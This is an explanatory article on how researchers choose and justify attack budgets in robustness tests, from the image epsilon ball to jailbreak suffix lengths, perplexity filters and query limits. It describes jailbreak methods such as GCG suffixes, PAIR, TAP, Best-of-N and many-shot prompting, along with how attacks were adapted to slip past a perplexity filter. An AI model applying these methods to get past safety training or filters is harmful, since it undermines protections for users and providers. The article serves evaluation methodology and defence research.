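# How attack budgets are chosen and justified in language model robustness research

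## What is an attack budget, and why did image research settle on epsilon?

An attack budget is the stated limit on what an attacker may change, try or spend in a robustness test. In such a test, researchers act as the attacker. They search for inputs that make a machine learning model fail and report how often they succeed. That success rate means little without the budget, because a model that withstands an attacker who may alter five characters of a request can still fail against one who may rewrite the request a thousand times. Researchers who study image classifiers, which assign a photograph to a class such as "cat" or "lorry", largely agreed on one kind of budget, called epsilon, which is a small cap on how much each pixel value may change. Research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, has no equivalent standard, and papers limit anything from the length of a prompt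 to the number of training steps an attacker may run.

### Attackers, access and success

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples, which are inputs given a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model misclassify what it had classified correctly. In one demonstration, a change too small to see made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, label a photograph differently.

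Anyone who claims a defence against such inputs has to describe the attacker it should stop. This description is called a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list its usual parts as the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivial to refute, since an attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's stored weights. The budget puts numbers on the capabilities. For knowledge, most threat models give the attacker either white-box or black-box access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and can compute gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

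The usual attack on a language model is a jailbreak, an input that makes a safety-trained model comply with a request it should refuse. A judge decides whether the model complied. The judge may be a person, another model, or a rule such as a search for stock refusal phrases. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Image researchers also report an ASR, the share of test images that the attack causes the model to misclassify. They don't need a judge because every test image comes with its correct label.

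### The epsilon ball

Take an input x and a measure D of the distance between inputs. The epsilon ball around x is the set of all inputs x′ for which

D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

An attacker with budget ε may submit only members of this set. In the maximum norm, a common choice for images, D is the largest change to any single pixel value. The attacker may therefore change every pixel at once, as long as no value changes by more than ε.

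The best-known setting is ε = 8/255. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, on which 8/255 is about 0.031. This setting lets each stored value change by up to 8, so 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, while 3 may become anything from 0 to 11 because values can't go below 0. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. With up to 17 options for each value, the ball around one image holds up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780.

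Nobody can try them all, so attackers approximate. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the whole contest as one formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The formula reads from the inside out. For an image x with label y, the attacker picks the change δ from the permitted set S that makes the loss L (the model's penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible. The defender then picks weights θ that keep the average of these worst losses low. The attacker searches for δ with projected gradient descent, which moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clips any value outside the ball back to its boundary, and repeats.

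### Where the customary values came from

Goodfellow and colleagues based their early choices of ε on the properties of the data. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than 1/255 of its range, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should ignore differences smaller than that. Their ε of .007 for GoogLeNet matched the smallest bit of the image after the network's conversion to real numbers. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used .25, more than thirty times as much, because nearly every pixel in those images is either ink or no ink, which leaves room for large changes, and people can still read the altered digits without difficulty.

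Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, chose their limit on ε partly by how the altered images looked. They attacked 50,000 ImageNet photographs with ε between 2 and 128 on the 0–255 scale, then kept ε to 16 or less in their further experiments. They wrote that changes of that size look like slight noise, if anyone notices them at all. They also chose this limit because the attacks still caused many errors below 16.

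Mądry and colleagues set ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. They wanted the set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left better measures of similarity to future work, but their main text derives neither number. It does give an upper limit, because an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label reliably. The range between the precision of the image file and this limit is wide, and researchers chose values within it by custom. The custom varied at first, and *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) followed the training method of Mądry and colleagues but used 4/255 on CIFAR-10.

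A later paper, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), uses sample images to argue that changes to CIFAR-10 images become visible at 16/255 and that a person no longer recognises the class at 30/255, which leaves 8/255 a comfortable margin. Two papers from 2026 justify 8/255 by precedent. *SORA*, a paper on more efficient robust training, adopts it as "similar to all previous works" and drops to 3/255 only for one greyscale dataset, where larger changes might be visible or alter the true class. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255 throughout, repeats the comparison at 8/255 because that value is common for CIFAR-10, and finds the same trends.

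Epsilon served two purposes. It stood for changes that people would not notice, making it a claim about perception and about attackers who need to stay unseen. It also gave every paper the same measurable problem. This second purpose depends on changes smaller than ε never altering what a picture shows. If that holds, the label of x is also correct for every x′ in the ball, and a computer can mark the model's answers on images that no person has looked at.

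### The objection that attackers do not work this way

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found well over fifty papers on defences that used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image and may change it by at most ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

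Attackers often have no need to keep their changes small. Someone who wants to fool a self-driving car at a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it, rather than subtly alter it as the literature often imagined. Spammers compose their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Malware writers need a program that still runs, but they can change everything else. The distance measure also tracks perception poorly. Moving a whole image sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

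Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its ε of 0.3. When the attacker could change background pixels freely, as long as the digit stayed legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a random straight line across the image, needed a median of six queries to produce an error.

The reply came partly from the same people. Goodfellow co-wrote both the critique and the 2014 paper, and the critique says that he and his 2014 co-authors meant the epsilon ball as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution they hoped would generalise. In a dissenting footnote, Goodfellow still defended research on small changes as basic science. Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, granted that the bound is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly, but still called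 work on it "a useful exercise". They argued that an attacker confined to the ball is usually weaker than a real one, so a model that fails against the confined attacker will almost certainly fail against the real one. A model that withstands the confined attacker may still fail against the real one.

That argument seems sound, but it defends the second job by giving up the first. Researchers still disagree about whether the toy problem produced the progress it was meant to. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) credit the shared bound with significant advances in image robustness, but add that it held back work on other kinds of threat model. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe robustness inside the ball as largely unsolved after a decade, but still want language model researchers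 to find similarly well-defined problems.

### Why the bound does not carry over to text

When an attacker alters an image and the classifier's answer changes, the new answer counts as a mistake only if the image is still close to the original. If the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, the model is right to answer "dog". A jailbreak, by contrast, has no original input from which to measure distance because, as Rando and colleagues point out, a model should never produce certain harmful outputs, whatever the input.

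Text is also discrete. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't shift a token by 8/255 as they could a pixel. Researchers can count edits instead, but the number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence that a complete rewording would have preserved. Discreteness also makes automated attacks on language models much less efficient than attacks on images, because gradients point towards places between tokens that don't correspond to any text.

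Judging whether an attack succeeded is also harder for language models. Every image in the ε-ball is assumed to keep the original's label, but open-ended answers have no equivalent. People disagree about what is harmful, and Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any answer short of a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is harmless. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) adds that language model research lacks a useful check. An image researcher can increase ε until the attack has to succeed, and if it still fails, the test is faulty. In early 2025, automated attacks on language models could fail even with no limit on the input, unless people put in considerable manual work.

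Researchers could still impose an artificial bound. Rando and colleagues mention limiting jailbreaks to a prefix of fixed length as one possibility, but observe that the field has mostly preferred to study attackers without such constraints. Researchers still use epsilon where the input is continuous, as with embeddings, the vectors by which a model represents tokens, and images fed to language models. Elsewhere they use a variety of budgets, and Boreiko and colleagues found papers reporting different combinations of fluency, number of queries, running time and jailbreak length.

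### Attacker limit and test effort

Some of these quantities describe the attacker and some describe the researcher. An attacker limit is a budget interpreted as a claim about what the assumed attacker can do. Test effort is how hard the researchers searched for a successful attack, regardless of what the assumed attacker could do. The CIFAR-10 results of Mądry and colleagues show the difference. Their model classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but only 50.0% against 7 steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% against 20 steps. Only the test effort increased between the two attacks, while the model and the attacker limit, ε = 8, stayed the same. The lower score was therefore a better estimate of the same robustness.

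Image researchers came to insist on this separation between the size of a change and the effort of finding it. Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who takes as much time as the best attack needs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, and the two are otherwise equally robust, the longer attack time does not make the first defence more robust. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compare attacks using ε to measure the size of the change and a separate cap on the number of queries used in the search. They added the cap because earlier comparisons had allowed some attacks more queries than others, which favoured the more computationally demanding ones.

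In language model research, it can be unclear whether a limit describes the attacker or the experiment. A limit of 100 queries may mean that a provider would block the attacker's account after 100 suspicious requests, or that the researchers stopped at 100. Schwinn and colleagues deliberately count computational effort among the attacker's capabilities, arguing that real attackers have costs. That is reasonable when the attacker has no other limit, but it means that a defense counts as an improvement if it makes an attack take ten times as much computation.

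### Five reasons for a budget

Much therefore depends on why a paper chose its number. The reasons on offer are of five kinds, and one paper may use several.

1. The budget was inherited from an earlier paper, as with 8/255 in *SORA*. Inheritance makes results easier to compare, but the number is only as good as the argument that first came with it. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) takes over a "relatively standard" bound of 0.5 in Euclidean distance for CIFAR-10 and scales it up roughly with the square root of the number of pixel values, which gives 3.5 for a set of larger photographs.

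2. More effort stopped helping. Mądry and colleagues settled on 20 steps for their hardest CIFAR-10 test because other settings lowered accuracy no further to speak of, and Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to confirm that doubling the iterations adds no successes. This can justify test effort. It cannot show that 8/255 is the right size of ball, and the plateau belongs to the attack in use; an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence, may go past it.

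3. The budget fits a realistic attacker. Gilmer and colleagues ask security papers to name at least one real system that motivates their rules. They suggest, for example, that a social media site might ban a user at the first prohibited upload, in which case a small number of queries is a fair limit. An attacker limit needs a reason of this kind if readers are to take it as a statement about the world.

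4. The budget fits the available computing. Kurakin and colleagues chose enough iterations for the attack to reach the edge of the ball and few enough to keep the cost manageable, which at ε = 8 came to ten. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* reports no search over values of ε, for the same reason. Such a number records what a laboratory could afford, and a richer attacker need not stop there.

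5. The budget is what can be proved. For some models researchers can certify that no input within a given ε of a particular test example will change the answer, so no stronger attack can overturn the result later. The price is a small ε. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues put the estimated robustness of the best unproven defences orders of magnitude above anything certified, and they noted that a proof covers only the examples it names. Most certification methods never scaled to large image datasets, according to Schwinn and colleagues, who expect the size of language models and the complexity of natural language to make the problem worse.

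## How are limits on an attack's length and wording chosen?

Before chatbots became the usual target, researchers attacking language systems mostly targeted text classifiers, such as models that label a film review positive or negative. Unlike a jailbreak, an attack on a classifier starts from an original text with a correct label, so researchers could try to adapt the image budget to text. They capped the number of characters or words an attacker could change, or required the altered text to stay close to the original in meaning. Papers on chat models dropped most of these limits and began to report the attack's length instead.

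### Word swaps and similarity scores

Researchers measure how close two words or sentences are in meaning by using a model to represent each as a vector, called an embedding, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The attack may use only changes that score above a threshold. Two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, worked this way, swapping words for near-synonyms until the classifier gave a wrong answer. Their designers meant the altered texts to keep their meaning and read naturally.

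*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes made by two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, preserved a text's meaning. It proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler had changed "riveting" to "baffling". A grammar checker found more errors in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's than in the originals. Judges shown a mix of real and altered sentences told them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

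Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new thresholds. TextFooler had required a similarity score of at least 0.5 between swapped words. Based on the ratings, they raised this to 0.9 and required 0.98 between whole sentences. With these thresholds and a grammar check, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on one set of film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews. Across five datasets, the drop ranged from 71 to 88 percentage points. The word threshold accounted for most of the drop. Without it, success on a set of short film-review sentences rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.

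The same experiments showed that TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack because its limits were looser, not because its search method was better. When Morris and colleagues held the limits constant, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under the loose limits and by 12.0% to 10.6% under the strict ones. However, under the strict limits GeneticAttack needed about 4,400 queries per text, while TextFooler needed 27.

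Thresholds set by human judgement are better justified than most numbers in this literature, but they only suit attackers who need to preserve meaning and grammar. A student trying to get past a plagiarism checker needs to preserve both, while someone distributing a pirated PDF needs the meaning to survive but doesn't need to hide the changes. The field also hasn't settled on the stricter values. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, report "no general consensus" on the limits and use a sentence similarity threshold of 0.8. (Different embedding models give different scores, so 0.8 in one paper isn't directly comparable with 0.98 in another.) They added two more rules by trial and error. One keeps the new text within 30 characters of the original's length, because their attack model had been producing very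 short sentences. The other stops the model from adding words like "however" to soften the sentence. The researchers added these rules to fix problems they noticed in their own experiment, not to match a known attacker.

### GCG's 20 tokens

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) dropped the requirement that an altered prompt resemble the original. They argued that a reader can nearly always see a changed token, and that a model should refuse a harmful request however it is worded. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), needs white-box access to the model. It leaves the request unchanged and appends an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens optimised until the model is likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

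GCG searched for a suffix of 20 tokens. Llama 2, one of the models it attacked, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of that length. At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist 256 replacements for each of the 20 positions, or 5,120 in total, then tries 512 of them and keeps the best. With 100 positions, the shortlist would grow to 25,600, and the same 512 trials would cover a fiftieth of it instead of a tenth. A longer suffix gives the attacker more possible suffixes to choose from but makes each step of the search less thorough, unless the researchers also use more computation.

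Zou and colleagues give no reason in the main text for choosing 20 tokens. They say only that all the methods they compared used the same number, which justifies using one length for every method but doesn't explain why that length is 20. Chat users can enter longer suffixes, and Zou and colleagues tested one by joining three suffixes together. This raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 29.1% to 24.2%, because GPT-4 more often failed to understand the input and responded with requests for clarification.

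Later papers reused GCG's 20-token suffix length along with its code. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) follows GCG's default settings, and *AmpleGCG* (2024), which trains a model to generate suffixes, keeps the "default length of 20". *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours with standard judges, reuses and partly rewrites the GCG code. Boreiko and colleagues adapted HarmBench's version and also set the suffix to 20 tokens. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) instead starts from ten placeholder tokens, though it attributes that choice to the original GCG setup.

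*HarmBench* contrasts older attacks, which make "bounded" changes, with the "unbounded" problem of automated red teaming, the search for any input that produces a harmful output. Under that definition, the 20-token suffix length is a setting of one search method, and so part of the test effort. Treating it as a limit on the attacker would contradict the problem these papers set out to solve.

### What happens when researchers vary the length

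Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, chose a suffix of 25 tokens because they found that length "nearly optimal", citing Gemma-7B as an example. Their attack randomly changes a few tokens of the suffix and keeps the change if it makes the model more likely to begin its reply with a word of agreement. The suffix follows a hand-written template many times its length, which the researchers had tuned in advance. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template alone succeeded on all 50 test requests. A 25-token suffix with this template is therefore a very different budget from a 20-token suffix without one.

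Other attacks keep improving well beyond 25 tokens. In *LARGO* (2025), the success rate of an attack that produces readable suffixes rose on Llama 2-7B from 13.0% at 50 tokens to 19.5% at 100, 42.0% at 200 and 65.0% at 300. *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (2025), however, cites a benchmarking paper in which success rises with suffix length and then plateaus, and itself optimises just one token, placed in front of a prompt written by another model, because this takes less time. Suffixes of GCG's usual length seem to contain few unnecessary tokens. *Mask-GCG* (2025) removes tokens that contribute nothing to the attack, which shortens suffixes by 7.5%, or one or two tokens out of 20.

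The length at which jailbreaks stop improving depends on both the attack and the defence. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses a simple test in which the only forbidden output is the word "purple", so nobody can dispute whether an attack succeeded. GCG was harder to run against models trained to resist attacks. The settings that worked used suffixes of 100 to 300 tokens, up to 3,000 optimisation steps, and in some cases a starting suffix written by hand. A test limited to the customary 20 tokens could easily have overstated how robust those defences were.

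The length of the attacks a defender trains on may matter less than one would expect. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) reports that training against short attacks also helps defend against longer ones. If so, training on short attacks can save compute and still be useful, but the test should use longer ones.

### Limits chosen because someone can prove something

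Two defences from 2023 come with guarantees that each depend on a numerical parameter. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, by Kumar and colleagues, proposes erase-and-check, in which the defender picks a maximum suffix length, d. The procedure deletes the prompt's last token, then its last two, and so on up to the last d. It runs a safety filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The procedure will therefore reject the prompt, whatever the suffix, as long as the filter flags the original request on its own.

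A 20-token limit on suffixes requires only 21 runs of the filter per prompt. The number rises steeply if the attacker may scatter tokens anywhere in the prompt, because the defender then has to try every combination of deletions. In a 50-token prompt, allowing three scattered tokens requires 20,876 runs, and allowing 20 requires more than 47 trillion. False alarms also increase, because the filter can wrongly flag each extra version of a harmless prompt. The choice of d therefore depends on how many runs and false alarms the defender can accept. A guarantee for 20 tokens covers the standard GCG suffix but not the 300-token suffixes of *LARGO*.

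SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, relies on the fragility of optimised suffixes. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, collects the model's responses and goes with the majority. Its guarantee assumes that the suffix stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. If a suffix has 100 characters and each character has a 10% chance of being changed in each copy, more than 99.9% of the copies break the attack when k is 2, but only about 7% do when k is 15. The defender can compensate by changing more characters, but this also garbles ordinary users' requests. Each copy also requires another response from the model.

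The d in erase-and-check limits what the attacker may add, and anyone can check whether a given suffix is within that limit. The k in SmoothLLM is instead a guess about how easily random changes will break the attacker's suffix. An attacker who knows of the defence can search for a suffix that still works after random changes, and if they find one, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Long prompts

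The attacks so far use length as room for an optimised string. In many-shot jailbreaking the length itself does the persuading. Earlier work had shown that a prompt containing a few examples of harmful answers can lead a model to imitate them. Anil and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, extended this to hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, followed by the real request. Andriushchenko and colleagues credit them with finding a predictable trend as the number of examples grows. It is a power law, roughly

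−log P ≈ C · n^(−α),

where P is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer, n is the number of examples, and C and α are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of n shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor, so P keeps rising and the curve offers no natural place to stop. The safety training that Anil and colleagues tried mostly made the attacker start from a worse position, and did little to slow the improvement from there.

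A test with eight examples thus measures one point on a curve and doesn't show the results at other points. But the attacker does face a real limit here, the context window, which is the maximum amount of text a model can read at once. Companies publish its size, so a tester can justify a budget by filling the window. The attacker's budget then grows whenever a company releases a model with a longer window. The company could shorten the window again, but then other users couldn't submit long documents either.

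### A limit on fluency

Most GCG suffixes look like gibberish, and a provider could simply reject gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues built a threat model on this idea. They limit how improbable the attacker's text may be, and measure this with pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams. From a collection of 1 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Reddit posts, they counted how often each token follows each other token. The probability of a token w_n after the token w_(n−1) is then

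P(w_n | w_(n−1)) = C(w_(n−1), w_n) / C(w_(n−1)),

where C is the number of times the pair, or the single token, occurs in the collection. They add 1 to the count of every pair so that a missing one doesn't get a probability of zero. The perplexity of a stretch of W tokens is

PPL = ( ∏ 1 / P(w_n | w_(n−1)) )^(1/(W−1)), with n running from 2 to W.

Perplexity here is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of the pairs of adjacent tokens. The filter slides a window of 8 tokens (seven pairs) along the prompt and rejects the prompt if the perplexity in any window reaches 38,276.

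Because the measure is an average, a window can pass despite one very improbable pair. If six pairs in a window each have a probability of one in a thousand and the seventh has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity is about 7,200 and the window passes. If a second pair also has a probability of one in a billion, the perplexity rises to about 52,000 and the prompt fails. A prompt with a mistyped word or an unusual name can therefore pass, while a string of random tokens is unlikely to.

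Boreiko and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that 99.9% of 10 million held-out windows of ordinary text pass. On a separate set of 27,630 everyday chatbot instructions, 99.9% of whole prompts also passed. The researchers chose the other two settings, sequence length and window size, by testing against 95 GCG suffixes, so the filter's design depends partly on the attack it was meant to catch. Bigrams separated normal text from them better than longer sequences did, because most longer sequences are rare even in normal writing. Windows of 8 and 16 tokens both caught all 95 suffixes, and the researchers chose 8.

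They tested five attacks on ten models with 300 requests from *HarmBench*: GCG; the random-search suffixes of Andriushchenko and colleagues; AutoDAN, which repeatedly combines and alters hand-written jailbreaks; BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens to which the model assigns high probability; and PAIR, in which one language model rewrites prompts aimed at another. The table gives each attack's average success rate without the filter, with the filter, and with the filter after the researchers adapted the attack to use only text that passes it.

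| Attack | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| BEAST | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

(For GCG with the filter, the paper prints an average of 0.09, but that is the sum of its ten results. Their mean is about 0.01.)

The last column shows that the filter lowers the adapted attack's success rate by seven percentage points on average, although the middle column alone suggests that it stops the best attack completely. The drop was larger on some models, such as Llama 2-7B, where success fell from 82% to 63%. The adapted suffixes pass the filter but are still unreadable. They contain many common words in no sensible order, because the filter checks each token only against the one before it.

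The perplexity limit is realistic for someone who attacks a service with a perplexity filter. Boreiko and colleagues point out that such filters are an established defence, which the chipmaker NVIDIA recommends for commercial use, and that many attack papers already try to produce fluent text. Without a filter, attackers have no reason to prefer common word pairs, and anyone can download all ten models in the comparison and run them unfiltered. In the threat model, the attacker has the weights but must still get past the provider's checks. That combination makes most sense for a person who develops an attack on a downloaded model and then sends it to a company's chatbot, and the researchers found that attacks that passed the filter often transferred in this way.

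A provider who wants the filter would still have to decide how many legitimate users to turn away. At a stricter threshold that rejects 5% of ordinary text, the random-search attack struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2-7B. That ordinary text is mostly English, however. When Boreiko and colleagues translated the test requests, with no attack added, the filter rejected 68.7% of them in Finnish and 29.0% in German, against 0.3% in English, so a chatbot with Finnish customers could not use the threshold of 38,276.

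The stronger argument for the limit is that it makes attacks comparable, much as epsilon did for images. The same bigram counts apply to every model, and checking a prompt takes only a table lookup. When the researchers used Llama 2-7B's own estimate of perplexity instead, the adapted attack succeeded just as often, at 62% of 50 requests, but needed several times the computation. They saw no extra safety in return for that computation. However, the limit restricts wording and not length, so in this comparison GCG had 20 tokens, BEAST had 40, and random search had 25 plus the long template.

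## How many attempts is the attacker given?

Limits on length and wording apply to each prompt separately, so an attacker can still send thousands of short, fluent prompts. Papers on black-box attacks therefore usually state how many attempts the attacker gets for each harmful request. Published limits range from 10 to 10,000 attempts, and the definition of an attempt varies between papers.

### What counts as an attempt

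Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced the PAIR attack in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. In each step, the attacker's model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a judge model scores the answer. If the judge finds no jailbreak, the attacker's model receives the answer and the score and writes a new prompt. Each step therefore takes three model calls, but Chao, Robey and colleagues count only the call to the target. They run the attack in 30 separate streams, each starting with an empty history and lasting up to three steps. The same limit could be described as 3 steps, 30 streams, 90 target calls or 270 model calls.

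Target calls are the sensible unit if the limit represents what a provider might notice, because the provider can't see the models an attacker runs elsewhere. In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) also count calls to the attacker's model and to a model that repairs badly formatted output, but not calls to judges. By this count, PAIR needs 35.3 calls per successful jailbreak. Counting only target calls would roughly halve that figure, because every PAIR prompt takes one call to the attacker's model and one to the target.

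Conversations also make it unclear what counts as one attempt. Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose an attack that takes several turns, each of which requires a call. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) instead invent a whole dialogue, including the model's replies, and send it in one call, which they count as one attempt.

Sending the same prompt again is a new attempt only if the answer can change. Chatbots usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature 0, a model picks the most probable token every time, so ten calls with the same prompt return nearly the same answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) argues that a result for N attempts is meaningful only if the attempts differ, and recommends checking this by counting the distinct responses to each request and dividing by N. In its main experiments,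 the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00.

### How papers chose their limits

The "twenty queries" in the title of PAIR's paper describe a typical result. The limit was 90 queries, split into 30 streams of three steps each. In the revised 2024 version, the average number of target calls per success ranged from 10.0 on Vicuna-13B to 56.0 on Llama 2, and exceeded twenty on four of the six models that PAIR broke. Chao and colleagues kept each stream to three steps because most successes came in the first or second, and because the attacker's model began repeating itself in very long streams. These reasons do not explain the choice of 30 streams.

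An average over successes also leaves out the calls used in failed attacks. PAIR succeeded on only 3% of requests on Claude Instant 1.2, compared with 48% on GPT-4, but its averages of 13.7 and 23.7 calls per success make the Claude model look easier to break. If every failure used all 90 calls, PAIR made about 2,900 calls per jailbreak on the Claude model and about 120 on GPT-4.

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In each round, the attacker's model writes four variations of every prompt it has kept, an evaluator model discards the off-topic ones, and the target answers the rest. The ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round, for up to ten rounds. This allows slightly fewer than 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 target calls, because the search starts from a single prompt.

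Mehrotra and colleagues chose these settings so that TAP and PAIR would exchange similar numbers of queries and tokens with the target. On GPT-4, TAP averaged 28.8 calls per request and succeeded on 90% of requests, while PAIR averaged 39.6 and succeeded on 60%. But attacks with similar averages can have very different limits. On Claude 3 Opus, TAP averaged 116.2 calls, which is more than PAIR's limit of 90, and some of its lead there (60% to 24%) may come from the extra calls. A further test on GPT-4 Turbo supports TAP's design. A version without branching, run 40 times per request, succeeded on 48% of requests with an average of 33.1 calls, while the full version succeeded on 84% with 22.5. TAP also saves target calls by having an evaluator discard some prompts before they reach the target, and the evaluator's own calls aren't counted. Without this step, the average on GPT-4 Turbo rose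 to 55.4.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, gave the attacker far more attempts and a far simpler method. Best-of-N makes random changes to a request, such as scrambling letters or switching capitals, and keeps sampling until an answer counts as harmful or the budget runs out. The budget was 10,000 samples for text and 7,200 for images and audio. They wanted to see how success grows with the number of samples, so the budget describes their test effort more than any particular attacker. After 10,000 samples, the attack had succeeded on 89% of 159 *HarmBench* requests with GPT-4o and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stopping at 100 samples would have given a success rate of 41%, and a single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time.

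Some papers from 2026 set much lower limits. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compares four attacks, including PAIR and TAP, on the first ten target calls of longer runs. All four get the same number of calls, but the comparison favours attacks that start quickly. With its original settings, TAP can use four calls in its first round and 16 in its second, so a limit of ten may stop it partway through the second. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues allow 100 attempts and list the budget among the attacker's capabilities. They call such a limit realistic because every attempt uses queries and computation. This is a reason to set a limit, but it doesn't explain the choice of 100.

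### From one try to many

Suppose one try at a request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 tries. Similarly, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand, but their search had already stopped at the false alarms, so some of their success curves level off too early.

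ASR@B is the share of requests on which at least one of the first B attempts succeeds. The formula with K = B gives the chance for each request, and averaging those chances gives ASR@B. Averaging p first gives the wrong answer whenever some requests are easier than others. In the table, every set of requests has an average p of 0.2.

| How p varies between requests | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
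|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every request | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 for half, 0 for the rest | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 for a fifth, 0 for the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Spread between 0 and 1, mostly near 0 | 20% | 50% | 71% | 84% |

Extra attempts make no difference for a request that always succeeds or never does. For a given average single-try ASR, ASR@B is highest when all requests are equally hard, so putting a published single-try ASR into the formula gives an upper limit, often far above the true value.

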